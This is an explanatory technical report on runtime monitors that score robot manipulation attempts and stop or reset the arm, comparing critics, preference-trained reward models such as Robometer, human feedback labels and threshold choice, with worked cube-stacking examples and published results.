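# Using learned preference and critic scores to stop or reset a robot at runtime

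## What a runtime monitor does while a robot works

A runtime monitor is a program that scores a robot's attempt at a task while the robot is working and can interrupt the attempt when the score turns bad. It runs alongside the policy, the learned controller that turns camera images, the robot's joint positions and usually a written instruction into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output robot actions.

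In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) traces VLA failures to changes as small as a different object shape, different lighting or a reworded instruction, and argues that designers may be unable to foresee them. The same VLA can also complete a task once and fail it the next time, so it may help to stop a bad attempt and let the policy try again. In *ACRO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this and compared 600 simulated kitchen trials with and without it. The system rescued 70 attempts that failed on their own and ruined 26 that had succeeded on their own. Most design questions about a monitor concern how to rescue more attempts without ruining more.

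### One control cycle

In a made-up example, a robot arm has to pick up a red cube and set it on a blue one. Without intervention, the policy succeeds in 60% of attempts. An attempt, or rollout, is one execution of the task from the start to success, a stop or the time limit. Each attempt lasts 400 control steps, and the monitor produces a score every four steps, or 100 per attempt. Some real policies succeed less often than this one. When Lee and colleagues had a physical arm stack cubes, the VLA succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts alone and in 11 of 20 with their monitor and its retreats.

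Each of the 100 readings belongs to one turn of a loop:

1. The cameras and joint sensors deliver a fresh observation.
2. The policy proposes an action chunk, meaning several actions planned at once. In the simulated tabletop tests of Lee and colleagues a chunk covers 16 steps.
3. The monitor scores the situation, and in some designs the proposed chunk too, before the arm carries it out.
4. The monitor combines the new score with earlier ones into a running score. Lee and colleagues put the last eight scores through a logistic regression, a simple formula that converts them into a predicted chance of failure.
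5. The monitor compares the running score with a threshold, the value at which it raises an alarm.
6. With no alarm, the arm executes the first four of the 16 planned actions, drops the other twelve, and the loop starts again. With an alarm, the robot stops, hands over to a person, backs up or resets.

Dropping three quarters of each plan lets the next plan start from what the cameras show now. It also determines how often the monitor takes a reading. An error that begins just after one reading can't raise an alarm until the next, and Lee and colleagues took readings only every ten steps in the simulated kitchen.

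An alarm doesn't always interrupt the robot. In their system, the arm responds by backing up along the path it has already travelled, but if no suitable earlier position is available, it continues with the planned actions.

### Errors the monitor can make

Suppose that at reading 38 the gripper closes on a corner of the red cube and the cube slips out. The policy may detect from the next images that the gripper is empty, go back down and grasp the cube properly. The slip is then a recoverable error, meaning one after which the policy can still complete the task without help. But the arm may instead move on to the blue cube with nothing in its gripper, open the gripper above it and stay there until time runs out.

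An alarm at reading 39 would be useful in one of these futures and harmful in the other. A false alarm is an alarm in an attempt that would have succeeded if left alone. A missed failure is a failed attempt in which the monitor raised no alarm. Both definitions depend on how the attempt ends, so an alarm can be false even when it coincides with a real problem, such as the cube's slip.

When a monitor interrupts a working robot, nobody can check directly whether the alarm was false, because nobody sees how the attempt would have ended. Researchers can instead run the monitor on recordings of uninterrupted attempts, or run the same simulated attempt twice from the same starting conditions, once with the monitor and once without, as Lee and colleagues did for their 600 trials.

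Agia defines and scores failure detectors in the usual way. A detector receives the history of states and actions up to the present step and returns either "ok" or "failure". A warning at any step of an attempt that fails counts as a true positive, and no warning throughout an attempt that succeeds counts as a true negative. A warning at reading 99 of the empty-handed attempt therefore counts the same as one at reading 39, although it leaves hardly any time to try again. For this reason, Agia reports detection time, the step of the earliest warning, as a separate measure.

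### What the score stands for

Two monitors can both output 0.4 and mean quite different things by it.

A critic is a model that estimates how things will turn out. Its estimate from the current state is written V, and its estimate from the current state together with a proposed action is written Q. Lee and colleagues define both as probabilities:

- V(s) is the probability that the policy completes the task within the time limit, starting from situation s.
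- Q(s, a) is the probability that it does so if the robot first executes action a and the policy then carries on.

V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might propose. In the cube example, V averages 0.6 at the start of an attempt because the policy succeeds 60% of the time. If the gripper is now off-centre, V might be 0.5 because the policy sometimes corrects itself. But if the policy has just proposed a chunk that closes the gripper on the cube's corner, Q for that chunk might be 0.2.

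These numbers belong to a particular policy and a particular time limit. A clumsier policy facing the same scene has a lower V, and so does the same policy with only ten steps left. V also need not fall much when the cube slips, if this policy usually picks up what it drops. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, draw the distinction that matters here: an estimate of future success bears on whether a setback can still be repaired, and a measure of how much of the task is complete right now does not. (Some authors define V as an expected sum of rewards. The dependence on the policy is the same.)

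A preference model learns from judgments of which of two behaviours is better. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each behaviour a utility u and sets the probability that A beats B to 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)). This probability depends only on the difference between the utilities, so A has a 73% chance of being preferred whether the utilities are 1.2 and 0.2 or 7.2 and 6.2. As Liang and colleagues note, the values are meaningful only for ranking items like those in the training comparisons. An engineer therefore can't tell from a utility of 1.2 whether the red cube will end up on the blue one. To use utilities to decide when to stop the robot, the engineer has to find out from recorded attempts which values tend to precede failure.

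Other monitors predict failure directly. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that takes the VLA's internal features as input and outputs a single score for the likelihood of task failure, so that the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help. A high score is a bad sign here, rather than a low one as with V and Q, but the rest of the loop works the same way.

### Why a good ranking is not yet a stopping rule

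Papers on monitors often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt has a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 100 attempts at cube stacking include 40 failures and 60 successes, there are 2,400 pairs of one failure and one success, and an AUROC of 0.94 means that the monitor ranks 2,256 of them correctly.

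Lee and colleagues report that the lowest Q in an attempt separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.94 on SimplerEnv, a simulated tabletop benchmark, and 0.97 on RoboCasa, the simulated kitchen. Even with AUROCs this high, the monitor raises a false alarm in about 20% of the attempts that would have succeeded, at the threshold they chose. At that threshold, it caught 76% of failures on the tabletop and 85% in the kitchen. At the tabletop rates, the monitor in the cube example would catch about 30 of the 40 failures in 100 attempts and raise false alarms in 12 of the 60 good attempts.

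Part of the gap arises because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. It doesn't specify a threshold or account for the harm of interrupting a successful run or missing a failure. A team whose robot handles glassware and a team whose robot stacks toy cubes could use the same critic, with the same AUROC, and reasonably choose very different thresholds.

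Hindsight accounts for more of the difference between the 0.94 and the 76%. The AUROC of 0.94 uses the lowest Q of an attempt, which isn't known until the attempt is over, while the alarm has to run on the latest eight scores. At reading 39 the monitor has only 39 scores, and a dip that will turn out to be the low point of a success can look much like the start of a failure.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. One of the models, RoboReward, grades an attempt from 1 to 5. Fully completed attempts were about twice as common in the top tenth of its ranking as in a random draw. But its grade fell at only 4.4% of the moments when the state of the task got worse, such as when the robot dropped an object, because five grades are too coarse to register most changes. RoboReward's designers meant it for judging finished attempts. Someone who chose a monitor by how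 well it ranks finished attempts could easily end up with one that hardly ever reacts in time.

### Three jobs for one model

Engineers use the same kind of scoring model in at least three places, and results from one don't carry over to another automatically.

In training, the score serves as a reward, and the policy learns behaviour that raises it. If the model wrongly gives high scores to a gripper hovering over the blue cube, training will produce a policy that hovers. When the score is used to choose among candidate actions, the policy proposes several chunks at once and the robot executes the one with the best score. Only the order matters, so a critic that rates every chunk 0.3 too high does no harm. A runtime monitor uses the score to decide whether a single attempt is bad enough to interrupt. The same constant error could keep it from ever interrupting unless the threshold is raised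 to match.

Lee and colleagues tried the last two uses with one critic. In the ranking version the VLA proposed eight chunks at each query and the robot took the one with the highest Q, an adaptation of an earlier method named RoboMonkey. In the interrupting version the critic triggered a retreat. These were the success rates:

| Test | VLA alone | Critic ranks eight chunks | Critic interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
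| SimplerEnv (240 trials) | 49.6% | 47.5% | 60.0% |
| RoboCasa (600 trials) | 60.7% | 64.8% | 68.0% |

One likely reason for the difference is that picking the best of eight chunks can't help much when the arm is in a position from which all eight are poor. The comparison is limited because the team made its own adaptation of the rival method, and because the interrupting version can also move the arm to a better position. But it shows that a critic can be useful for interrupting on a benchmark where it is useless for ranking.

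*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, puts runtime monitors in the same demanding class as training rewards. It argues that in both cases some process searches for inputs on which the score is wrong, so one rare blind spot is enough to make the score unusable. This is plainly right for training rewards, but it seems too strong for a monitor over a policy that no longer learns, because nothing in the policy adapts to the score. The survey also observes that calibrated failure detection works for a frozen policy and weakens once someone trains the policy against the detector. The rest of this report covers the use of scores to interrupt a robot, mostly with a policy that stays fixed.

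### Task failure and physical danger

So far, "failure" has meant that the red cube does not end up on the blue one. In most published monitors, failure likewise means not completing the task. Agia defines it that way, *SAFE* outputs a likelihood of task failure, and Lee and colleagues' V and Q are probabilities of completion.

Task failure and danger to people can occur separately. An arm that drops the cube in an empty room fails its task without hurting anyone. If a technician leans into the workspace while the arm carries a well-gripped cube, the arm may strike the technician and still build the stack. A critic trained only on stacking outcomes would probably not lower its score at any point in that case.

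Wan and colleagues separate checks on physical constraints from checks on task success. They describe a safety layer by Thumm and Althoff that permits an action only if the arm can come to a full stop before a person could enter its range. This check depends on the arm's geometry and the person's possible movements, not on how well the task is going. Its assurance holds only while its assumptions about the robot and the person are accurate.

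Wan and colleagues report that, across the benchmarks that check a safety property separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. Similarly, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, accept reliability as evidence of safety only when researchers tie it to a specific hazard, such as a collision or excessive force. They use "safety" broadly, to cover both physical safety, which they connect with industrial standards such as ISO 10218, and operational safety, which includes avoiding states where the robot can no longer justifiably continue on its own. A task monitor can help the robot avoid those states.

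Agia separates erratic failures, in which the policy's plans contradict each other from one moment to the next, from failures in which the arm moves consistently but makes no progress. The two kinds overlap. A monitor should catch erratic motion quickly because the arm could hit its surroundings, but it can usually take longer to respond to a lack of progress.

Lee and colleagues did not rely on their runtime monitor for safety. They ran their real-robot trials in a separated workspace, with a researcher watching and an emergency stop within reach. The design of their loop alone justifies these precautions, because the critic produces no scores while the arm is backing up. In one simulated run, the arm backed up for 50 steps.

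## Training a score from preferences and human feedback

People often find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to score a single attempt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) based its training on such comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot. They could pick the better clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the team dropped the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

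A monitor needs a score for one attempt at one moment, so training has to infer a score for each step from answers like "clip A is better." The resulting scores lack something important for deciding when to stop a robot.

### From comparisons to a score

Let r be the score that the model gives to one step of a clip, and let R be the sum of r over all the clip's steps. The Bradley–Terry model turns each sum into a positive strength, e^R, and makes a clip's chance of winning proportional to its strength:

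P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(R_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

This is the formula from the previous section, the logistic function of the difference in utilities, with each clip's summed score as its utility. Suppose the clip in which the gripper closes squarely on the red cube has a sum of 3, and the clip in which it closes on a corner has a sum of 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip 88% of the time.

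Training adjusts r until the predictions fit the answers. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks the square grasp and 2.13 if the person picks the corner grasp.

People also make mistakes on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. The prediction never exceeds 95%, however far apart the sums are, so one careless click adds at most about 3 to the loss and can't change the scores very much.

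This procedure does not consider whether the robot completes the task, so comparing clips from two failing attempts still produces a winner. The meaning of "better" also depends on the source of the labels. RoboMonkey, the ranking method in the previous section, learned from synthetic preferences that favour whichever action is closer to an expert's. The survey by Liang and colleagues lists human judgments, labels from vision-language models and the order of frames in a video as other sources.

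### The missing zero point

Now add the same constant c to the score of every step. The sum for a clip of k steps rises by kc. If both clips have k steps, the difference becomes

(R_A + kc) − (R_B + kc) = R_A − R_B

The constant c cancels, so the predicted preferences and training penalties stay the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the right value of c, however many there are.

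In the cube example, the monitor takes 100 readings per attempt. Suppose one preference model gives an attempt an average of −0.02 per reading, for a sum of −2. A second model that adds 0.05 to every reading but is otherwise identical gives a sum of +3, yet it ranks every compared pair the same way. If an engineer stops the arm when the sum turns negative, this attempt ends early under the first model and may finish under the second. The comparisons don't determine the zero point, so a negative sum is meaningful only once something else has fixed it.

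Moving the threshold by 5 would not fully fix this, because the offset adds only 1 by reading 20 and doesn't reach 5 until reading 100. A fixed threshold on a growing sum therefore gets steadily easier or harder to cross, for reasons unrelated to the cube. A sum over only the latest eight readings doesn't drift this way, because the offset always adds 0.4 to it. The engineer can raise the threshold by 0.4 to match.

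Comparisons between clips of different lengths would determine the constant, but probably not usefully. If one attempt has 100 readings and another has 60, an offset of 0.05 per reading changes the difference between their total scores by 2. Training could therefore adjust the constant to fit people's preference for quick attempts, and the constant would then reflect that preference instead of a boundary between good and bad.

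Christiano and colleagues call the position of their rewards "underdetermined" and rescale them to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. This suited their purpose of training a policy. In a monitor, however, a score of zero represents the average of the behaviour used for the rescaling. Even a policy that stacks the cubes in 95 of 100 attempts still produces many below-average scores.

### Ways to anchor the score

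The easiest reference point to obtain for the score is a set of known successes. An engineer can run the model over 50 recordings of successful cube stacking and note the lowest running score in each. A live score below nearly all of those minimums is unusual for a success. This method requires no recorded failures, but an attempt that succeeds in an uncommon way will also look unusual.

Progress labels put fixed numbers on the scale, such as 0 for the untouched scene and 1 for the finished stack. They are easy to assign when a demonstration is good but hard when it is bad. For example, it isn't obvious how much progress an arm has made if it has carefully carried the red cube to the wrong place.

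The engineer can also compare the live attempt's score with that of a reference, a recorded success cut to the same length so that the unknown constant cancels. A difference of zero then means the attempt is as good as the reference so far. However, a slow attempt compares badly with a fast reference even when it is going to succeed.

With recordings of both successful and failed attempts, the engineer can fit a formula that converts the score into a probability of failure. That probability is the most useful number for deciding when to stop the robot, and fitting the formula adds information about outcomes that the preferences didn't contain. The formula holds for the policy that produced the recordings but may not hold for the next one. With many such recordings, the engineer could skip the preferences and train a critic on the outcomes.

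### How Robometer combines preferences with progress

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the survey's Liang and colleagues) presents a general-purpose reward model for robot arms. The model takes an instruction and one or two videos, and is built on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with about four billion parameters. Progress labels anchor the model, and comparisons let it learn from attempts without these labels.

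Given one video, Robometer estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability of success at each frame. Each estimate depends only on that frame and earlier ones, so an engineer can use it while a robot is working. Given two videos, Robometer also predicts which one better carries out the instruction.

Training minimises the plain sum of three losses:

- The preference loss penalises a wrong choice between the two videos.
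- The progress loss applies to successful demonstrations. Frame t of a video with T frames has a target of t/T, so the target halfway through is 0.5. The model spreads its estimate over ten bins between 0 and 1, and the average over the bins is the progress score.
- The success loss has a target of 0 for frames clearly before completion and 1 for frames after it. The team leaves out frames just before completion because they are visually ambiguous.

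The second and third losses require knowing when the task was finished, but operators often keep recording afterward. The team watched ten videos from each data source, marked the moment of completion by hand, and used these marks to set one cut-off for the whole source. If the endings within a source varied too much, they used that source only for comparisons.

Robometer uses a small network that takes two videos as input and outputs a choice between them, instead of giving each video its own utility as the Bradley–Terry model does. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also tried a Bradley–Terry version and compared how well each model ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts on robots and scenes outside the training data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance, the joint comparison scored 0.64 and Bradley–Terry 0.33. However, a monitor that uses the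 joint comparison needs a second video to compare with the running attempt, because the network can't give a preference score to a single video.

#### Where the comparisons come from

The team generated the video pairs automatically, without having people compare them one by one, in three ways. Some pairs compared a successful attempt with a failed one, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one, under the same instruction. Others compared a video of the right task with a video of a different task. For the rest, the team made an artificial failure by playing part of a successful video backwards.

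In a rewound video of cube stacking, the arm carries the red cube towards the blue one and then retraces its path. The original forward segment is preferred to the rewound video, and the progress targets decrease during the rewound part. Leaving these pairs out of training lowered the ordering score from 0.64 to 0.48 and the average gap between final scores for successes and failures from 0.32 to 0.15. Leaving out either of the other two kinds of pair hurt performance less.

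Real failures look different from rewound videos. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that a dropped object falls forward in time. In a real slip, the red cube tumbles onto the table while the arm carries on, but the rewound video shows it travelling back in a closed gripper. Training on rewound videos can teach a model that undoing work is bad without showing it what a slip looks like.

Genuine failures should help with this, and Robometer's training data, RBM-1M, includes them. It holds about 1.06 million video-and-instruction pairs from 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. About 140,000 pairs come from collections that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. Some of the simulated failures are successful demonstrations that the team replayed with random noise added to each action.

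The team tested the contribution of failures in a smaller experiment, training on some suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and testing on another:

| Training | Ordering of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and preferences, successes only | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Progress and preferences, with failures added | 0.92 | 0.46 |

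The last row includes 1,929 failed attempts in addition to 1,709 successful ones. This is good evidence that comparisons improve a score even if the robot never uses the preference output.

#### Eight frames at a time

Robometer always receives eight frames per video in training. If the number varied, the model could learn to score videos by their length instead of by what happens in them. At runtime, it receives the first frame, the current frame and a sample of the frames between them.

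Early in an attempt the eight frames are close together, but at step 400 of the cube example they are about 57 steps apart. If the arm drops the cube and picks it up again within 50 steps, the whole episode can fall between two frames. This is harmless if only the present position matters, but it can be a problem if the robot has to remember what it has already done. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge this limit for long tasks. They also note that the model gets no information about contact forces or grip stability, so it may not detect a weak grasp until the cube visibly moves.

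### Testing Robometer as a failure detector

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 recorded attempts by a Franka Panda arm at seven tasks, in scenes outside the training data. Thirty attempts succeeded and 70 failed, with partial completion counted as failure. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills. In the other half, the robot stalled or ended the attempt too early.

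At each point, the stopping rule computes the Pearson correlation between time and the latest few progress estimates, and it flags a failure the first time this correlation falls below a threshold. The team gives settings only for its illustrated examples, which use a threshold of −0.5 and the latest five estimates, or nine in one case. The overall results may have used different settings. If the program flags nothing, or if the success output reaches 0.5, the attempt counts as a success.

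Suppose five successive progress estimates for the cube are 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.22. Their correlation with time is −0.87, so the program flags a failure. The rule does not measure the size of the fall, so a drift from 0.504 to 0.500 in four equal steps, which has a correlation of −1, also triggers it. Estimates of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50, which could come from a gripper hovering over the blue cube, have a correlation of zero and do not trigger it. The rule therefore catches a stalled arm only if the estimates happen to drift downwards at some point.

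Adding a constant to every progress estimate would not change the correlation either. The rule therefore works without a zero point, because it uses only the direction of change. An engineer could also apply it to per-step Bradley–Terry scores, although a downward trend in those scores does not necessarily mean that the robot is losing progress on the task.

The team compared Robometer with four alternatives. Token uncertainty measures how unsure a robot policy is about its own output. Besides RoboReward, they included VLAC, another trained reward model, and GPT-5-mini, a general model from OpenAI. These are averages over the seven tasks:

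| Method | Failures flagged | Successes not flagged | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty | 0% | 100% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| RoboReward-4B | 69% | 63% | 0.74 |
| Robometer | 77% | 70% | 0.81 |
| VLAC | 95% | 10% | 0.16 |

Robometer flags a larger share of failures than RoboReward and a smaller share of successes, and none of the others offers a usable balance between the two. It would flag about 54 of the 70 failures and 9 of the 30 successes. At the same rates, in 100 attempts at cube stacking with 40 failures, it would catch about 31 of the failures and interrupt about 18 of the 60 successful attempts.

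The F1 column is a poor guide. F1 combines the share of failures that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Token uncertainty catches no failures, so its F1 should be 0, but it is listed as 0.48, which fits only if the team scored it on recognising successes. The same seems to apply to VLAC. Because 70% of the attempts failed, a monitor that stopped every attempt would have an F1 of about 0.82 for failures, slightly above Robometer's.

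Robometer also performed worse on some tasks than its averages suggest. On towel folding, it flagged 54% of failures and left 56% of successes unflagged, which is close to chance. The 30 successes are spread over seven tasks, or about four per task, so a single attempt can change the percentage of successes left unflagged on a task by about 25 points.

The test is limited as evidence about stopping a robot because it did not use the preference output and ran on recordings. Comparisons helped train the network, but the rule uses only progress and success. As the team states the rule, a success prediction clears an attempt even if the progress score dipped earlier, but a live monitor would already have stopped the arm at the dip. False alarms could therefore be more frequent on a working robot than the 30% in the table.

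On the survey's own videos, Robometer detected 26% of the moments when the task went backwards, and only 18% of the setbacks it reported were real.

### Good and bad labels from a person watching

A person can also judge an attempt directly while it happens. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) presents CEILing, a training system built around such judgments. A teacher watches the robot while holding a gamepad. Steps are labeled 1, for good, by default. If the attempt goes wrong and would be hard to correct, the teacher presses a button to change the label to 0, where it stays until the teacher presses again.

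If the error is easy to fix, the teacher steers the arm instead. Each corrected step gets a weight equal to the ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps recorded so far. With 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, the weight is 9, which keeps the uncorrected steps from outweighing the corrected ones.

The labels train the policy. The loss for each step is the label times the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. A step labeled 0 has zero loss, so the policy learns neither to repeat the action nor to avoid it. After ten initial demonstrations, 100 attempts on the real robot took about 20 minutes. The labels never stop the arm, but the teacher can stop it if it moves dangerously.

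An engineer could reuse the labels for monitoring by training a second model to predict the teacher's 0s and stopping the robot after enough predicted 0s. Unlike a preference, a 0 means "unsatisfactory" without any comparison. The labels also partly separate serious errors from small ones, because the teacher steers through the small ones. But the policy alone may not be able to correct an error that a person can correct easily.

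#### What a late press does

CEILing controls its robot 20 times a second, so a press that comes one second late mislabels 20 steps. Suppose the cube slips and the gripper grasps it again two seconds later. If the teacher reacts one second late both times, the labels change to 0 one second after the slip and back to 1 one second after the new grasp.

There are 40 negative labels, the correct number for two bad seconds, but the first 20 bad steps are labeled 1 and the first 20 steps after a successful recovery are labeled 0. A model trained on many such attempts may score the slip as normal and the recovery as a problem. The monitor would then raise its alarm just after the policy had corrected its own mistake. If the teacher forgets the second press, every remaining step of a good attempt is labeled 0.

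*Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in the LeHome Challenge 2026 for folding clothes, deals with delay in a similar setting. Its author let the policy fold on a real robot and took over when it began to fail. The five seconds before each takeover are given zero weight in training, so that the policy doesn't learn the moves that led to the failure. A monitor could be trained on the same five seconds as examples of an attempt going wrong, but some of them would still show good behaviour, since not every error starts exactly five seconds before the takeover.

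#### What inconsistent labels do

Two teachers may also disagree about the same attempt. One gives negative feedback as soon as the gripper is off-centre, and the other waits for the cube to fall. A model trained on both will give intermediate scores to an off-centre gripper, and how many of those scores count as negative will depend on where the engineer sets the threshold.

Even rare errors add up when a rule counts bad readings. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of wrongly marking each reading in a flawless attempt as bad, independently of the others. Over 100 readings, it would mark 10 as bad on average, and a rule that stops the robot at the tenth bad reading would interrupt about 55% of flawless attempts.

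Real errors won't be independent. In CEILing, one press can produce 60 negative labels in three seconds, all from one human judgment. A model trained on these labels is likely to make its mistakes in runs too, so waiting for several bad readings in a row offers less protection than it seems to.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a press measures. Chisari and colleagues write that TAMER, an early system for learning from human feedback, effectively treats the feedback as a value like Q. Another earlier method they describe treats it as Q − V, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy usually does in that situation.

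The choice between the two kinds of feedback matters most once an attempt can no longer succeed. If the cube has rolled off the table, Q is close to zero for every action, so feedback based on Q stays bad. But Q − V is also close to zero, because no action is worse than the usual one. A person judging actions by Q − V would have no reason to keep pressing "bad", and the count of negative labels would level off even though the robot should stop.

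### Preference scores on working robots

A limited literature search found no test in which a preference score itself stops a deployed manipulation policy. Such a test may exist, but for now the evidence for stopping a robot this way is indirect.

*Reward-DAgger* (2026) describes the closest case, a system that interrupts the robot during a run based on its progress, calling for a human operator when a reward model's output indicates trouble. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, that reward model is Robometer, with no further training. The operator takes over by remote control, and the recorded corrections are used to improve the policy. On a real robot running the VLA π0.5-DROID, the researchers kept the settings chosen in simulation and evaluated each version of the policy in 20 attempts.

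*Reward-DAgger* reports that its system rarely called for help during attempts that were succeeding, whereas two rival methods often did, particularly in early rounds. This low rate of false alarms is encouraging, especially because the settings carried over from simulation to a real arm. However, the system was designed to collect useful corrections, and an unnecessary call for help takes some of an operator's time but doesn't necessarily spoil the attempt. A false alarm would do more harm if it triggered an automatic stop.

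Robometer has also ended live attempts by itself, during policy training. In an experiment by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, its success output was used to determine when an attempt was complete, and a person only put the objects back. The policy's success rate at moving a bowl out of a dish rack rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. Detecting that the bowl is on the table is easier than predicting that it will never get there, and this experiment again did not use the preference output.

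Preference-trained models that act on a running policy mostly choose among candidate actions, as RoboMonkey does. Even this can hurt performance when the model doesn't suit the situation. The survey by Liang and colleagues cites a study in which a RoboMonkey model cut a policy's simulated success to under a fifth on instructions designed to expose weaknesses.

Robometer's preference output could be tried as a monitor fairly directly, by comparing video of the live attempt with video of a recorded success cut at the same point. On pairs of recorded attempts of different quality from unfamiliar scenes, Robometer picked the better one 82.5% of the time, but this did not test it on a robot halfway through its task. Developers would still need recorded outcomes to establish how many times the live attempt must be judged worse before the monitor should stop the arm.

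## Training a critic to predict success or recoverability

A critic learns from recorded outcomes instead of comparisons, so its score can have a fixed meaning from the start. The engineer still has to choose whether it should predict success or recoverability, and the choice matters because critics trained on these two outcomes can give the same moment opposite scores.

### Four critics and a dropped cube

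Suppose the red cube slips out of the gripper and lands on the table ten centimetres away, in plain view. The policy learned from demonstrations in which nobody dropped anything. The arm therefore carries on to the blue cube with an empty gripper and never goes back. An engineer could have trained a critic to predict any of these:

- **Success if this policy continues.** The score is close to 0. This is V from the first section, and the critic of Lee and colleagues predicts it.
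- **The time an expert would need to finish.** A skilled operator could pick up the cube and stack it in perhaps six seconds, so the score barely changes.
- **The chance of returning to the starting state.** If a second policy can pick the cube up and put it back, the score might be 0.9.
- **Staying inside a safe set**, meaning a set of situations that meet chosen conditions. "The cube is visible and within reach" still holds, but "this policy can finish from here" does not.

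Only the first critic clearly gives a reason to stop the robot. The next two are more useful after the alarm, because they indicate whether a person could finish the job or a reset would work. Using them to trigger the stop can cause false alarms. For example, a robot that cracks an egg into a bowl can't put it back in its shell, so the chance of returning to the start falls to zero just as the task succeeds.

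Whether a robot recovers from a mistake can depend on its policy. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated attempt in which the vision-language-action model π0 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and finished the task. For another task, fitting a square nut over a peg, they tested a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. Its training included no recoveries, and it never tried again after dropping the nut.

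### Labels for a failed attempt

Suppose a recorded attempt at cube stacking goes well until the cube slips at reading 38, and then continues to the time limit at reading 100. Its only label is "failed". Training needs a target for every reading, and these are four ways to produce one:

| Target | Reading 20 | Reading 39 | Reading 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome, copied (1 = failure) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
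| Rising risk label | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo return (−1 per reading, −100 for failing) | −180 | −161 | −100 |
| Bootstrapped value, same rewards | Critic's value at 21, minus 1 | Critic's value at 40, minus 1 | −100 |

Copying a failed episode's outcome to every reading gives reading 20, which was healthy, the same label as the slip. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) objects to this practice, using the example of a robot that grasps a carrot properly and fails only when placing it in a bowl. The copied label marks the good grasp as a failure too.

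Labelling every frame with the final outcome of its attempt produces labels that are wrong about when the error happened but right, on average, about how such attempts end. If 100 attempts look alike at reading 20 and 40 of them later fail, the best-fitting prediction there is 0.4, the correct probability of failure. The problem is scarce data, because a set of 300 attempts contains many thousands of frames but only 300 outcomes. A large network may learn to recognise individual recordings by a shadow or the cube's exact position. It can then assign a high risk to the healthy start of a failed attempt for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

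*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses a rising label instead. In a failed attempt of T steps, step t gets the label t/(T − 1), counting from zero, and every step of a success gets 0. Early steps of a failed attempt therefore count as only slightly risky, and nobody has to mark where the failure began. But the labels in a failed attempt depend only on how far through it each step comes, so a slip at reading 5 and a slip at reading 95 produce the same labels. The score is also no longer a probability of failure. If 40 of 100 similar attempts fail and training weights all labels equally, the best fit at reading 20 is about 0.4 × 0.19, or 0.08, rather than 0.4.

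A Monte Carlo return sums the rewards from one step to the end of the recording. Wang and colleagues use rewards like those in the table for their comparison methods, with a large penalty for failing. In a failed attempt, even the steps before anything went wrong have the full penalty in their returns. As with copied outcomes, averaging over enough similar attempts corrects this, but a small data set leaves the averages noisy.

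Bootstrapping replaces the rest of the recording with the critic's own estimate for the next step. The simplest version is temporal-difference learning, or TD(0). If reading 21 of the failed attempt resembles reading 21 of many successes, its value will reflect those successes and raise the value of reading 20. However, any error in the value of reading 21 also passes to reading 20. Information about success moves back one step at a time, and Wang and colleagues note that it often fades over a long attempt. The healthy part may then keep a poor value because that information never reached it.

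### What the rising label changed in ReAP

Liu and colleagues compared copied and rising labels on recordings of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, doing ten simulated tasks. They used each type of label to train both their own image-based detector and SAFE-MLP, a small network from *SAFE*.

The main measure is time-weighted accuracy, the average of two numbers. One is the share of successful attempts that trigger no alarm. The other is the average credit for failures, where an alarm at the start counts as 1, one halfway through as 0.5 and no alarm as 0. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that always raises an alarm immediately. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm, regardless of timing. Alarm time is a fraction of the attempt's length, with missed failures counted as 1.

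| Monitor | Label | Time-weighted accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | Copied | 0.498 | 0.797 | 0.925 |
| SAFE-MLP | Rising | 0.622 | 0.687 | 0.641 |
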